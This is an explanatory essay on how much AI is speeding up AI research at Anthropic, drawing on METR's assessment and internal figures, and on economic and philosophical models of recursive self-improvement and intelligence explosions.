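Anthropic has published more than other companies about how much of its own work AI does. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI tends to use more lines of code for the same job. Thomas Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, points to an experiment from early 2025 in which developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before. For example, Kwa's colleagues made one that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on each other,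 which may have hundreds of lines but be of very little use.

Kwa then estimates how much more research an engineer does if the extra code is as good as the old. His simplest model treats research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to people. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M*, and *β* is the share of time the engineer spent coding before AI, research output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. For an engineer who spent half their time coding and now produces eight times the code, that is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work.

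If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code, a rough central estimate from the same experiment, the eightfold rise in code amounts to a rise of only 4.4 times, and the estimated gain in researchers' productivity falls from 2.8 times to about 2.1. Researchers who work faster also still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Allowing for that, Kwa estimates that even the 2.8-fold gain from eight times as much code would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. His assumptions are fairly generous, though his colleagues disagree with some of them.

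Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can also be unreliable. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI tools if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

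In an early-2025 experiment, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had actually taken 19 per cent longer, with an uncertainty range from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). METR thinks that newer tools probably do save developers time, but it has struggled to measure how much, partly because some developers run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because finishing a pointless task ten times faster adds little value.

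Anthropic's newer measure, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, counts tasks instead of lines. Anthropic uses it to claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In February, Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work. By August it was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

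A count of tasks is harder to inflate with wordy code, and small rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, although Claude is rating its own contribution. The index also doesn't measure how much each task matters. An AI might lead a quarter of the tasks but contribute much less than a quarter of the progress if people keep making the most important decisions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

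METR tried to measure the progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

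The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based also on evidence it can't publish, METR judges that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

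The number depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that some of the acceleration never happened. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

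The result also rests partly on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit another explanation, that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The newest internal models' scores make that explanation hard to believe, but outsiders can't run the tests on those models.

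METR's researchers guess that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

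The public case is weakest on whether AI caused any speed-up, though this matters most for recursive self-improvement. The index would rise in the same way if a company sped up because it hired better people or fixed an old problem. METR says it saw evidence on whether AI was the cause, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

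There are some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and it says that criticising redactions might make this harder. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

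Anthropic's public statements, if anything, understated how much AI had sped up its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company reported in August that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic admitted that the factor might well be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

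If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

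Cotra's figure is surprisingly close to the staff's, but squaring a number magnifies any error in it. With 1.4 instead of 1.9, the researchers would have sped up far less. The doubling's implications for the future also depend on whether such gains compound.

METR concluded that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work may be slower.

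Nobody has published a comparable study of another company. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warned that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Better tests of public models may not fill the gap. Two weeks after the assessment, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most useful in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

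### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Anthropic's own descriptions suggest that AI has sped up its work mostly by testing people's ideas quickly, rather than by coming up with good ideas. Kwa quotes an April 2026 document in which the company called the acceleration "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". An employee whom Anthropic quotes said that people have the ideas, and models carry them out and test them roughly ten times as fast as before. Both descriptions date from the spring of 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do.

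AI is good at repeating research that people have already done. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, which doesn't require the model to come up with the research idea. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were scoring close to the maximum.

The agents that studied weak supervisors went further, since they designed their own experiments. But they were trying to raise their score on a fixed scale, and after each experiment they could see how close they were to the top. A researcher looking for a new way to train models usually has no such scale and may not know whether a better result is possible.

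AI is also getting better at choosing what to try next. In Anthropic's test of such choices, the best model's win rate rose from 51 to 64 per cent in about five months. But the researchers in those sessions were often trying to explain a specific problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, so a good answer was more likely to be a sensible check than a new idea.

Even an AI that chose experiments perfectly might fail to find a new method, because experiments usually help to choose between ideas somebody has already had. Suppose there are 1,000 possible settings for a training run, and a well-chosen experiment can rule out half of those that remain. A perfect experimenter needs ten experiments to find the best setting (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while a careless one might need hundreds. But if the best method isn't among the 1,000, even the perfect experimenter won't find it.

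A new method can also look bad at first. Its parts may work only together, so a researcher who adds one part sees the score fall and reasonably gives up. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is one way to preserve such ideas, though it also preserves many bad ones. An agent that overrates its results may also stop searching too soon.

Most human researchers never invent an important method, so an AI that couldn't invent one might still be as good as an ordinary researcher. But an AI that designs its successors on its own would need to do at least some of what the best researchers do.

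Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems. Great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. The argument fits METR's findings, since Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled while people still made the most important contributions to training. It also explains how a loop that includes people could keep getting faster for some time.

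Such a loop needs people to keep up with it, though. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, so someone has to choose which to test next. When the human researcher was already doing well, Claude's suggestion on that kind of decision was better only about one time in five.

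## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before, and whether an explosion follows depends on that.

### Does a better designer make a better successor?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they reject. First, people build an AI about as intelligent as they are. Soon afterwards, someone extends the method to produce "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human. AI+ designs a better system, and after enough rounds of this the result is "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

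The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that AI can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the 49th system will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). The thesis only has to hold for about that many generations to produce this result. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the systems will never get more than about 21 per cent above the human level, however many are built.

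Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. His main example is Alan Turing. Chalmers thinks Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional through dozens of generations. Thorstad also doubts that Turing's machines had any design ability, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. These are good objections, and they leave the thesis as a guess.

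Chalmers says the argument needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming, which the Omegas rely on, is one such ability. But an explosion in programming ability would change the world only if other abilities rose with it. A system might become extraordinarily good at writing AI code without getting better at persuading voters. Chalmers expects enough abilities to rise together, partly because a system that was brilliant at design could build other systems with the skills it lacked. If no explosion happens, he thinks the most likely reason is that people or the AI systems themselves choose not to build successors.

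### Chain reactions and growth curves

In his 2013 report on the returns to reinvested thinking, Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised this average to 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

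The reaction took as long as two minutes to double only because it couldn't grow without the neutrons that appear late, which are about 0.6 per cent of the total. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied the reaction by 1.0006 each generation, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that rate takes about 1,150 generations in either case, so the difference in time comes entirely from the length of a generation.

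Yudkowsky uses the nuclear reactor only as an analogy, to distinguish three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further improvement takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial copies of a great mathematician achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which might eventually double every month or every year. In an "explosion", an AI uses its gains to improve its own mind so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. People have never been able to do this. Their brains stayed essentially the same as they invented farming, science and computers.

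There is historical evidence for all three. Chess programs have needed exponentially more computing power to keep raising their ratings at a steady rate, which suggests a fizzle. But algorithms also improved. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a later program was rated about 500 points higher while using about a fifth of the computing power. The chipmaker Intel had to spend exponentially more on research, but its chips improved faster than its spending rose. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers these cases, and that it makes no sense to pick one curve from history and assume that AI will follow it. He recommends modelling the causes instead.

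The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a chart on which computing power kept doubling at its historical pace, even after a cheap computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once such minds existed, and Kurzweil replied that they were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found this implausible, because engineers who thought a million times as fast would hardly need as many months to develop the next chip. The past trend depended on how fast people can do the research, so it can't settle what would happen with different researchers.

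### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would take a long period of accelerating growth, and such periods are rare. In 1960, a famous model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad therefore thinks anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs to give unusually strong evidence.

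Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew about 18-fold. He says replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

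This evidence seriously weakens a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which calculates an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of doing so. Bostrom supposes that the difficulty falls as the AI gets more intelligent, and calculates that its intelligence could then grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. To support this, he assumes that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort behind better chips grew, so the same history suggests that improvement was getting harder.

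Thorstad also objects that hardware is nearing physical limits, with the smallest transistors only about ten atoms across, and that one step nobody can speed up will hold back the whole loop. Slow code review already does this at Anthropic. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

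Whether improvement is linear depends on the scale, though. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program's rating rises steadily, those odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had noticed the same weakness in his own argument, since the proportionality thesis can hold on one scale and fail on another. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much better the program would be at AI research, which is what matters most here.

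In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad partly by defending a weaker claim, which they say is easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. They also use a mathematical model to argue for strong growth. Models of this kind already assume that ideas get harder to find, so this objection alone can't refute them.

### The standard equation

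The economist Charles Jones published the usual starting point in 1995, in a study of how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In recent work on AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given capability requires, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency rises.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1 | At *A* = 2, the same result takes half the computation |
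| *L* | Research labour | The number of researchers at work |
| δ | Productivity of each researcher | Doubling δ doubles the speed of progress |
| λ | How much extra researchers help, at most 1 | At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make 1.62 times as much progress |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes the same staff 1.41 times as long as the last |

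The value of λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. (This β is unrelated to the β in Kwa's estimate of engineers' productivity.) If the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows because ideas get harder to find. Jones argued that technological progress had continued for so long because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

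AI can supply more researchers without any new people or chips. Suppose AI does all of the research. If *C* is the computing power available to run it, the amount of labour is *L* = *CA*, because an AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same machines. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With *C* fixed, δC^λ is just a constant, which can be called *k*. Writing *r* for 1 + λ − β leaves

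dA/dt = k A^r

*r* is an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when *A* rises by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating on its own. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson) calls this acceleration a "software intelligence explosion" when it happens on a constant amount of hardware. Prometheus on its first Friday would be an example.

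Since *r* = 1 + λ − β, *r* exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* makes the next one 1.41 times as hard, because ideas get harder to find. But the doubled workforce makes progress 1.62 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. If the values are swapped, the next doubling is 1.62 times as hard and the workforce only 1.41 times as productive, so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

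Moore's law, Thorstad's example of ideas getting harder to find, could have been an example of acceleration if the researchers had been programs running on the chips they improved. Over the 43 years in which the research effort grew 18-fold, a doubling every two years would have made chips about three million times as dense. If the number of researchers had grown in step with density, there would have been three million times as many of them to do work that had become only 18 times as demanding. In practice, acceleration would have been less straightforward, since chips also need factories, which cost more with every generation, and very large numbers of researchers get in each other's way. We can also infer little about algorithms from this example; the next section gives the measured values for those.

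### Whether copies count as colleagues

The equation treats a million copies of an AI like a million human researchers. In an online discussion of his paper with Davidson, Kirk-Giannini defended this by imagining a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a top AI company. He thought copies of Ava might well do better than the same number of new employees, because a company that keeps hiring eventually has to hire less able people. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones.

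A reader agreed that the first few Avas would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company made up entirely of them would be a "literal groupthink factory", in which everybody had the same blind spots. The reader therefore expected λ to be lower for copies than for people. If λ were 0.5, a million researchers would get only as much done as a thousand who never duplicated each other's work. Economists have estimated λ from human research teams, whose members have different training and disagree with each other, so those estimates may be too high for identical programs. But a company could give each copy different instructions, data and training, and copies may find it easier than people to share what they learn.

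Ord also objects that the model doesn't describe an intelligence explosion. *A* measures efficiency, so a higher *A* means more researchers of the same quality, and he calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, because an AI that could also make its successors cleverer would presumably do so. But more labour wouldn't necessarily improve AI's other abilities. Ord suspects that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that a program can't score.

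### What a small difference in *r* does

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.7 a year, so that *A* is initially growing at a rate of 70 per cent a year. When *r* isn't exactly 1, the time needed to reach a given level of *A* is

t = (A^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1−r))

A thousandfold gain at *r* = 0.8 takes (1000^0.2 − 1) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 21 years. When *r* is 1, the time is ln(*A*) / *k*.

| *r* | First doubling | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
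|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.06 years | 21 years | 85 years |
| 1 | 0.99 years | 9.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 1.2 | 0.92 years | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |

After one year, *A* would have reached 1.93, 2.01 or 2.13, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell these values apart reliably. About two decades later, *A* would only just have grown a thousandfold in the slowest case. In the fastest case, where *r* = 1.2, the equation would already have broken down, because it makes *A* infinite after 7.1 years. Bostrom's assumptions correspond to *r* = 2.

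A larger *k* shortens all of these times in proportion but doesn't change the pattern. If *r* were below 1, a company that gave every researcher a better AI assistant might double its pace of progress once and then see the pace fade again. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which analyses a similar model with delayed feedback, concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop can sustain itself. The loop sustains itself only if the gain that comes back through it makes up for the growing difficulty. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with *r* above or below 1.

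The value of *r* may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to fall if something the researchers need, such as data or computing power for experiments, becomes scarce, so a real acceleration could still end after a few years. Ord adds that measurements of *r* over a limited period can't prove or rule out an unlimited explosion, because later changes could offset a weak or strong start.

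### Generation time

Few people, if any, believe that an AI's capability will literally become infinite. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must become dominant before that point. One missing factor is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation lets every tiny improvement speed up research immediately, whereas a real AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can contribute to research.

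If *r* is 1.2 but improvements arrive only once every three months, the thousandfold gain takes 6.5 years instead of 5.3. After seven years, shortly before the smooth curve would become infinite, *A* has reached about 4,800. It continues to grow faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date. This holds whatever rule sets the size of the gains, because only a finite number of three-month generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

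Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for growth to become infinite at a finite date. The generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and the total gain must grow without limit. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

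Both conditions have to hold. With generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, capability never becomes infinite in finite time, even if each generation multiplies it by an astronomical factor. With times that shrink only a little faster, it does, even if each generation adds less than the one before. Ord therefore thinks that growth can easily be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, as with an AI that improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Such growth would not count as an "intelligence explosion" for Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, whereas Chalmers, in his 2012 reply to critics, required only a rapid rise to far above the human level.

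The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the classic example of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. Once the computers are twice as fast, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), at which point the speed is infinite.

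Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings are unaffected and take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold every year. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's version, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are a thousand times as fast after 5.25 years and a million times as fast after 7.75.

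The floor removes the infinity but delays the thousandfold gain by only about 15 months. Ord expects that growth in a real explosion would roughly speed up while AI shortened the loop, settle into a fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit. Physics might set that limit, but the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could also impose one much earlier.

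Even a one-time speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophical talk, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement might still change AI enough within a short time to matter for safety.

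### Prometheus by the hour

The times of day in Tegmark's story suggest that Prometheus needs only about 60 to 80 minutes for each redesign, and that it doesn't get faster. This estimate counts the system launched at nine o'clock as version 1.0 and assumes that each redesign adds one to the number. Version 2.0 then takes an hour, and the next three versions are finished by two in the afternoon, an average of 80 minutes each. If version 10.0 is ready at about eight in the evening, the last five took around 72 minutes each.

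By Ord's theorem, Prometheus isn't heading for infinite ability on that first day, but it can still improve very quickly. The nine redesigns would make it 512 times as capable by nightfall if each doubled its ability, or about 2.4 times as capable if each raised it by 10 per cent. The first redesign was modest compared with version 5.0, which suggests that the gains grow, at least in the first few hours.

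Producing a new generation every hour is hard to reconcile with how people build large models now. A 90-day training run lasts 2,160 hours, so training would have to become more than 2,000 times as fast to finish in one hour. Better algorithms could help, but if Prometheus learns to train ten times as efficiently, it can either train a model of the same quality in a tenth of the time or use the original time to train a better one. On a fixed cluster, hourly generations would leave very little computation for each new version.

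Prometheus could more easily complete a generation in an hour if it left its trained model alone and rewrote the software around it. Ord estimates that one turn of this loop can take seconds, while better training takes months and a new way of making chips takes decades. But he expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine would with its single fixed model. The tale requires nine generations in a row that are each as short as a software edit and as productive as a new training run.

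## Compute, experiments and estimates of the speed of improvement

Within minutes of its launch, Prometheus has done thousands of person-years of programming on a cluster that hasn't grown. The growth equation counts that labour in full. But AI researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, or ten per researcher. It then gets 100,000 AIs that are just as good at research. If the AIs shared the same chips equally, each would run one experiment about every eight years. They could use the time between experiments to plan better ones, catch bugs before a run starts and get more out of each result. People who worry about a "compute bottleneck" doubt that this would help much, because most ideas in AI have to be tried before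 anyone can tell whether they work.

Companies allocate compute as though experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. For a delivery firm's vans and drivers, σ is close to 0, because each van needs a driver and the firm won't buy two vans per driver however cheap vans become.

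Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine researchers (*L*) and experimental compute (*K*) into a single quantity, research effort. If the two matter equally at the start, their formula is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows how much research effort grows if the company gets more researchers but no more compute.

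| σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If compute is fixed and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 0.5, adding researchers can't more than double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, automated researchers can cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find so fast that a constant human staff would cause one too. They consider that fairly implausible.

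One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On this evidence, σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, because an idea that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one. In this version, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Better algorithms don't raise that number, since they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the best model equally. Frontier models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. With this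 model, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that AI researchers and experiments are like drivers and vans, where adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs they were comparing. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value that separates substitutes from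 complements.

The frontier-scale result also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. If AI systems could learn as much from an experiment as people learn from one a thousand times larger, they could run many more useful experiments on the same chips.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, which avoids the need to estimate σ. They say progress will keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product of three terms is greater than 1.

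| Term | What it measures | Value they use |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort | 1 |
| Effect of capability on research | Rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index | Unknown |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | Points gained on the index as algorithmic efficiency rises | 6.5, or about 4.5 points per doubling |

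The return to research is 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The other known term, 6.5, comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point in a model's score raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds enough capability to roughly double research effort, which is just enough to make the next doubling as fast as the last.

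Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the gain was about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The three terms then multiply to about 0.56, a little over half the strength the loop needs.

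The 9 per cent estimate may be too high for three reasons. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also came from a survey about Mythos Preview, but the score they used was for a different model. And the gain is in staff output, while research effort also includes experiments. If staff and experiments matter equally, quadrupling staff output only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4 per cent.

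But the figure averages over a period that began with almost no gain, so the most recent points were probably worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they don't rule out that it soon will.

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

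Cotra reasons in the other direction, starting from the doubling that METR found and inferring a roughly tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. She first concludes that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before, depending on how much methods used to contribute.

Suppose training compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. They don't have to speed up as much if they contributed most of the progress to begin with. If they had contributed four-fifths of the total, for example, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability.

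She then squares that factor to get the increase in labour, four to nine times. Squaring is correct only if σ is 1 and labour and experimental compute matter equally. Finally, she raises the increase to about ten times to allow for the easy ideas that months of faster research have already used up.

Cotra compares this speed-up to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers get ten days for every day outside. That is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

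The answer is very sensitive to her assumptions. The table gives the required speed-up in labour, before her final adjustment, if compute and methods previously contributed equally. The three rows use METR's figure with models from all developers included, its main estimate, and the top of its confidence interval.

| Overall progress | Labour matters more (70%) | Labour and compute matter equally | Compute matters more (70%) |
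|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 4.4 times | 7.8 times | 31 times |
| 2.8 times as fast | 9 times | 21 times | 162 times |

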